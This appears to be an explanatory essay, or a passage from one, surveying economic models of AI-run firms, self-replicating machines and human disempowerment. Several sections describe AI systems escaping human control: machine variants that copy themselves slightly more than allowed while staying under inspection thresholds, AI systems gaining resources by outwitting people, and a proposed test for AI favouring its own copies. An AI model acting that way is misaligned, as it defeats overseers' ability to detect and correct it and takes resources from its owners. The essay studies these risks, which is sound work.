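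He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union's strong traditions of workers' rights and social insurance might soften job losses. China's ruling party keeps tight control of the economy and could restrict AI for its own reasons. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. On this view, a forecast of disempowerment could help prevent it by alarming enough people.

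This is a persuasive objection to any forecast of a smooth, worldwide decline, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. Jedlička gives no estimate of how often resistance succeeds, and he notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene, but they worry that countries that hold back will lose ground to countries that don't, so the most powerful economies will be those where people have the least influence.

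If Jedlička is right, people will protect themselves mainly through strikes, votes and laws, and only slightly through what they buy. The writers could put pressure on the studios in 2023 because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on their employer. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-run police forces to make protest harder. People would therefore be best able to resist early on, when most still had jobs and rising incomes and saw little reason to resist.

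## Machine firms that sell to each other: a market without human buyers

Sellers still have some human customers even if people's share of spending falls to a few per cent. Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* considers whether an economy could lose them altogether. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to help humanity, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots because each change raises profits. An algorithm-run fund buys its shares. Finally, the mother disappears too, and the company sells its batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies.

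An economy of machine firms that sell only to each other could keep opening mines and building railways for centuries. All its firms would pass Alchian's test, but Alexander called such an economy "utterly pointless". He also called the scenario speculation and didn't expect the future to look like this.

### Steel and mining robots

The smallest market without human buyers has two firms. One buys steel to make mining robots, and the other buys the robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, both can expand without a human customer.

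Alexander doubted that anyone would deliberately set up a loop of companies that sell only to each other. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other buyers. Later companies could sell to people or to companies that already did, and so on up the chain. A steelworks may never deal with the public, but it exists because people want cars. A loop would satisfy nobody, so no one would pay to create it, and it could form only by accident. Similarly, he thought the chain of shareholders should end in people, however many companies own other companies.

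This is a good reason to think that loops will rarely start from nothing, but a weaker reason to think that existing firms won't gradually become part of one. A steelworks built to supply carmakers will switch to supplying robot makers if they pay more, whatever its founders intended.

Alexander's example of an accidental loop is from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million on Amazon. One program charged about 1.27 times its rival's price and the other slightly undercut its rival, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. Nobody bought the book. Programs can raise prices using few resources, whereas mining robots need ore that someone has to give up.

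### Would the owners of the ore sell it?

In *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by the American free-market Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Robert Murphy argues that robots can't multiply without human approval if people own the raw materials. He would assign property rights in space if robots were filling up the solar system. He compares the problem to cattle overgrazing public land, which happens because nobody owns the grass.

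This rests on a theory of prices that he takes from the Austrian economist Carl Menger. People pay for wine because they enjoy it, so bottlers pay for grapes, and so farmers pay to rent a vineyard. Every price in the chain depends on what the final customer will pay. A company with no final customer should therefore run out of money.

Suppose the steel firm and the robot firm have £1,000 in cash between them and pay outsiders £50 a year for ore and electricity. Their payments to each other don't change their combined cash, so they run out after 20 years unless somebody outside buys steel or invests. This objection is stronger than Alexander allowed.

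The link between the market and human welfare weakens if the owners delegate their decisions. Suppose the ore belongs to a fund that holds a retired teacher's savings, and the fund's AI manager is told to maximise the fund's value. The manager sells the ore for £50 to the loop of machine firms that trade with each other. Because the loop is growing fast, the manager spends the £50 on new shares in it, which returns the cash to the loop. This can continue indefinitely without anyone breaking the law, while the teacher's savings grow each year on paper.

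Murphy could answer that she is free to sell her shares and buy groceries. If she does, the loop loses its investor and someone has to start earning money from customers. But her power to refuse matters only if she uses it, and about a third of people in the search experiment never paid attention to a setting they could change in a minute.

Owners might also sell the mine itself. A reader of *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (Murphy, 2016) asked why efficient robots couldn't buy up all the land and raw materials. Murphy replied that a robot could act for itself only if its owner had deliberately freed it. But an AI-run company doesn't need to be freed before it can buy a mine, since companies already buy mines. Murphy's article also allows for machines to control any resources they obtain by serving the original owners. The owners' grandchildren could be left with neither the ore nor the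 proceeds. People who never owned any ore would have had none to withhold from sale.

The same reader asked what would happen if robots ignored property rights. Murphy replied that a robot might also go mad and kill everyone, but that this wouldn't be an ascended economy. That is fair as a definition, but an owner's refusal protects her only if somebody enforces it. The blogger Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems would keep the existing property system only if they would lose more than they gained by switching to another. One alternative would recognise only the property of AI systems. If they could switch to it without losing much, the ore owner would have little left to bargain with.

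### A hundred layers of suppliers

An economy could also drift from what people want without forming a loop. Alexander imagined a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a human customer, each serving the layer below it slightly wrongly, so that the hundredth might have very little to do with anyone's needs. He mentioned a proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from price differences a fraction of a second sooner.

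*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) analyses how such errors combine when AI systems delegate to one another. The gap between what the last system pursues and the person's welfare is the sum of the errors added at each link. If 100 links each overvalue some feature by £1, the last system overvalues it by £100. If each link is independently as likely to undervalue it by £1 as to overvalue it by £1, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about £10. Copies of one model would tend to make the same error, as shopping agents do, so their errors would add up.

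Competition also removes some errors along the supply chain. A supplier that adds £1 of useless cost to a tonne of steel loses business to one that doesn't, provided the customer can tell that the extra pound buys nothing. Murphy's chain of prices therefore works best where each firm can judge what it buys.

### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and all the electricity, and want only consumer goods. Each firm has one machine, which uses electricity to produce output that can become either consumer goods or new machines. Machines wear out after one round of production, so some of the output has to replace them.

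Each machine's software sets the number of copies, h, that the machine makes of itself. The machine makes these copies first, including the software, and then turns its remaining output into consumer goods. People can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets and can always unplug it.

Ely and Szentes leave the production function general. As an illustration, suppose there are 100 units of electricity, shared equally, and

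output = 400 × machines ÷ (machines + 100)

With 100 machines, output is 200. If h is 1, the machines use 100 of that to replace themselves, and people get the other 100 as consumer goods, which is the most they can get. With 150 machines, output rises to 240, but replacements take 150 and leave only 90 for people.

Suppose a copying error produces a machine with an h of 1.21. If a new machine sells for the same price as a unit of consumer goods, its owner earns as much from 1.21 machines and 0.79 goods as her neighbour earns from one of each, so she has no financial reason to get rid of it. If one machine in 1,000 is like this and nobody can tell which, these machines will outnumber the originals after 37 generations.

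There are now more machines than anyone needs, so their price falls to zero. Owners scrap the surplus and run the number that leaves the most consumer goods. But they can't tell which machines to scrap, so a new variant with an h of 1.44 spreads in the same way. Its owner earns less than her neighbours because the variant makes fewer goods and surplus machines are worthless. She may go out of business, but other firms already have copies. Alchian's test selects among firms, but here the software can spread even if the firm that used it fails.

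| Copies each machine makes first (h) | Machines that owners run | Output | New machines | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.21 | 82 | 180 | 99 | 81 |
| 1.44 | 67 | 160 | 96 | 64 |
| 2.25 | 33 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 3.24 | 11 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 4 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

In the last row, a machine would have to make four copies of itself before its first consumer good. Under this formula, no amount of electricity is enough for that, so electricity is worthless to people. If they leave the machines plugged in, the machines multiply until there are 300, each with just enough power to replace itself. People then get none of the output, even though it is 50% higher than at the start.

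This is the only stable outcome when buyers can't tell machines apart. A variant that made fewer copies would die out, and one built to make more wouldn't have enough electricity to do so. Ely and Szentes mostly assume that scrapping a machine costs something, but they report essentially the same result when scrapping is free, as in the table.

The model's ending is its least believable part. Owners earn nothing whether they run the machines or not, so they could switch them all off and start again with a single original machine. This is impossible in the model because every new machine carries its parent's software and nobody has kept a copy of the original. Real developers keep old versions, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o within days of replacing it. Boudry and Friederich would call the machines in the model feral, because people don't control how they reproduce.

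### How well buyers would have to see

If buyers could read each machine's software, they could pay a different price for each kind. Suppose they paid nothing for machines with an h above 1. A firm with a machine whose h is 1.21 would have to let it make 1.21 worthless copies before it produced anything to sell. The remaining goods wouldn't cover the cost of the electricity, so the firm would leave the machine switched off, and consumers would keep their 100 goods. But if buyers could see the difference and still paid the same for every machine, the variant would spread.

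Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between. Buyers get a reading of how many machines the parent produced, and the reading contains some error. They accept any reading that a normal machine could have caused. Even if they destroy every batch outside that range, a variant's growth per generation is

growth = h × chance of passing

Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and errors follow a triangular distribution, so larger errors are rarer. A machine with an h of 1.05 then passes 87.5% of the time, and its numbers shrink by 8% a generation. One with an h of 1.01 passes 99.5% of the time, and its numbers grow by about 0.5%. A small excess succeeds because halving the excess halves the variant's advantage but cuts its risk of detection to a quarter. Ely and Szentes prove that unless the readings are perfect, some variant is close enough to normal to spread.

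The proof does not establish how fast this happens. Starting as one machine in a million, the 1.01 variant would need about 2,800 generations to catch up with the originals. If the readings were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing variant would need about 276,000. With one generation a year, either would take too long to matter. Software that copied itself every hour would get through 2,800 generations in four months and 276,000 in a little over 30 years.

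The result also depends on how errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a 1.01 machine would fail 5% of the time and its numbers would shrink by 4% a generation. Buyers could then eliminate it by destroying every suspicious batch, even with very imperfect readings.

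Buyers in the model also judge each machine against whatever is normal at the time. If an inspector always rejected readings above 1.1, even after 1.01 had become normal, then with the triangular errors, machines that made more copies than that would fail often enough to lose ground. The drift would stop with people consuming 99 goods instead of 100. But no single buyer has much reason to keep to the old standard once all the machines on sale are about equally bad. Somebody would have to enforce it for all buyers, as the American states did when they tested kerosene.

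### The assumption that fails

Consumers in this model buy ordinary goods, know what they are getting and pay the right price. But firms don't know what they are buying, because they can't see the software in their machines. The first welfare theorem assumes that everyone knows what they are buying and that the market can price different things separately. Without these assumptions, a competitive equilibrium can exist in which people consume nothing.

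The efficient equilibrium still exists, but selection moves the economy away from it, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Korinek (2019) points out in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem covers the use of existing resources but not which technologies people develop. An economy could therefore use its machines efficiently even if people had developed the wrong ones.

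In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen discussed an earlier draft of the model and welcomed it as a formal version of claims mostly made in words. He suggested several changes that might soften the result, including letting costs rise as machines multiply. Costs already rise in the example above, because 100 units of electricity must serve more and more machines. This limits the number of machines to 300 but doesn't protect people, since the machines take their copies first. Rising costs would help more if a machine had to use much more output for its second copy than for its first, because buyers would notice its owner's falling sales sooner.

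Cowen also proposed richer contracts between people and machines. A machine that follows a fixed rule can't respond to a bonus, so in this model the contracts would have to be with the firms that sell machines. A seller could put up a deposit and lose it if the machine's descendants copied themselves too much. Small excesses are easier to detect in a family than in one machine. With the triangular errors, a single reading is typically wrong by about 0.04 copies. Averaging 100 readings from the same family reduces the typical error to about 0.004, so an excess of 0.01 would be fairly clear. Even smaller excesses would go undetected, but they would also spread more slowly.

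His third suggestion was a variant that multiplies by displacing other machines. If it only took over hardware its rivals were using, the number of machines would stay the same and people would lose nothing, unless the machines began using output to defend themselves.

### An economy that needs no people

In Ely and Szentes's model, people own everything. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) gives people and machines the same role. Both absorb goods, supply work, and grow or shrink in number depending on what they absorb. People absorb food and housing, and machines absorb electricity, chips and repairs. Economists normally call what people absorb consumption and what machines absorb investment, because they assume machines exist to serve people. Korinek drops this assumption, and his equations still balance when there are no people. He concludes that an economy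 "of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible".

Whether people do well alongside machines depends on what each can produce for its upkeep. In Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, people and machines do the same work on a fixed amount of land. The first machine added to an economy of people lets it support more people only if

(1 − α) × machine work per unit of upkeep > human work per unit of upkeep

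where α is the share of output that goes to the land. If α is 0.3, a machine must do more than about 1.43 times as much work as a person for the same upkeep. Below that, it uses up more than it adds, and the economy can support the most people by having no machines.

Above that level, machines could feed a larger human population. But people increase the number of machines the economy can maintain only while machines do less than 0.7 times as much work for their upkeep as people do for theirs. Machines productive enough to make everyone rich are therefore productive enough that the economy could maintain more of them without people. Whether the output supports people or more machines depends on who controls it.

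Korinek lists greater patience as one way machines could gain control without breaking any property rule. Suppose a family and an AI-run company start with equal assets that return 5% a year. If the family spends its returns and the company reinvests them, after a century the company's assets are about 130 times as large as the family's. Machines could also gain resources outside the property system, by outwitting people or using force. Korinek points out that a computer virus already takes resources without being conscious.

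One of his remedies is to reserve some property rights for people. If owners can't sell a piece of land to an AI-run company, their grandchildren will still have it. But the owners lose the income from a sale they might have wanted to make, and Murphy would presumably object to that.

A machine economy might also ignore people. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model two groups that each divide their money between their own products and the other's. Money spent outside the group is useful to it later only if the other group spends it back. If an AI group buys nothing from people, any steady human spending on AI products eventually leaves people without money, so people do better to trade among themselves. In this model, it is always an equilibrium for neither group to buy from the other, however good the AI products are.

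That would leave people no worse off than before AI, as long as the machines didn't want their land. But the result assumes that each group acts as one and never changes its spending pattern. A person who wants a cheap AI doctor won't turn it down just because paying for it takes a little money out of the human economy, just as a motorist wouldn't have paid extra for unleaded petrol to protect her city.

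### The welfare theorem with machines in it

Perrier asks what the first welfare theorem would have to assume to apply in such economies. The restated version sorts AI systems by role. A tool does what its technology dictates. A delegate, such as a shopping agent, chooses for somebody else. Neither has any welfare of its own in the theorem, but it also allows for AI systems whose welfare counts alongside people's. The usual proof still works if, on top of the original assumptions about prices and preferences, these conditions hold:

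- Everyone knows whose welfare counts before trade begins.
- Delegates choose what their users would want, or the market prices the difference and corrects their choices.
- Nobody manipulates other people's beliefs or wants without paying compensation or facing regulation.
- Buyers can check quality, origin and who is liable.
- Any right that affects people's welfare has a price or legal protection.

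The theorem is more useful as a checklist than as reassurance, because its conditions assume away most of the problems found in the earlier markets. Perrier presents it partly as a way to diagnose what has gone wrong. If a condition fails, the outcome may still be good, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

Perrier also derives a limit on the harm from delegation: a user can lose at most twice her agent's largest error. Suppose the agent's valuation of each coffee is within £3 of hers. At worst, it overrates an inferior coffee by £3 and underrates the best by £3, so the coffee it picks is at most £6 worse for her. An auditor who could measure the agent's largest error would therefore know the most she could lose.

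The ordinary theorem takes for granted the condition about whose welfare counts. Suppose AI-run firms use 99 tonnes of steel and people use one. If the firms' welfare counts, giving people another tonne would make someone worse off, so this division could be Pareto efficient. If it doesn't count, the extra tonne would help people and hurt nobody, so the same division is inefficient. Perrier leaves open whether any AI system has welfare, and prices can't settle the question because they would be the same in both cases.

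### What would count as evidence

All of these are models or thought experiments, and none uses data from an actual machine economy. They can show that certain outcomes are consistent with competition and private property, contrary to what many people assume, but not that those outcomes are likely.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, tries to measure how much of the economy already goes to machines. He classifies American spending in the second quarter of 2018 as 68% human, 18% machine and 17% shared (government spending). The total exceeds 100% because Americans imported more than they exported. He thinks the machine figure is much too low, because companies record most of what AI systems absorb as running costs. But it could just as well be too high, since it includes equipment such as bakery ovens, which exist to feed people. We couldn't tell an ordinary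 investment boom from the start of an ascended economy by a rising machine share alone.

Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, would be more informative. Alexander's worry would gain support if a growing share of steel and electricity went to companies whose products still hadn't led to anything for households ten or fifteen years later. If heavy investment in AI were followed by cheaper or better goods for people, that would support Murphy. His argument also depends on how owners behave, so researchers could check how often shareholders overrule automated managers and how much profit companies pay out to people instead of reinvesting.

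Ely and Szentes's mechanism is the easiest to test soon. A researcher could ask AI systems to divide a budget between a customer's work and new AI systems, and check whether they spend more on successors or copies of themselves than the customer wants. The mechanism works only if this bias passes from one generation to the next and survives buyers' attempts to remove it. If developers found such a bias and removed it with each new release, as OpenAI has promised to do with flattery, people would be keeping the danger under control. It would be much more worrying if the bias stayed just below what audits could detect while the AI systems that had it took over more of the work of building their successors.
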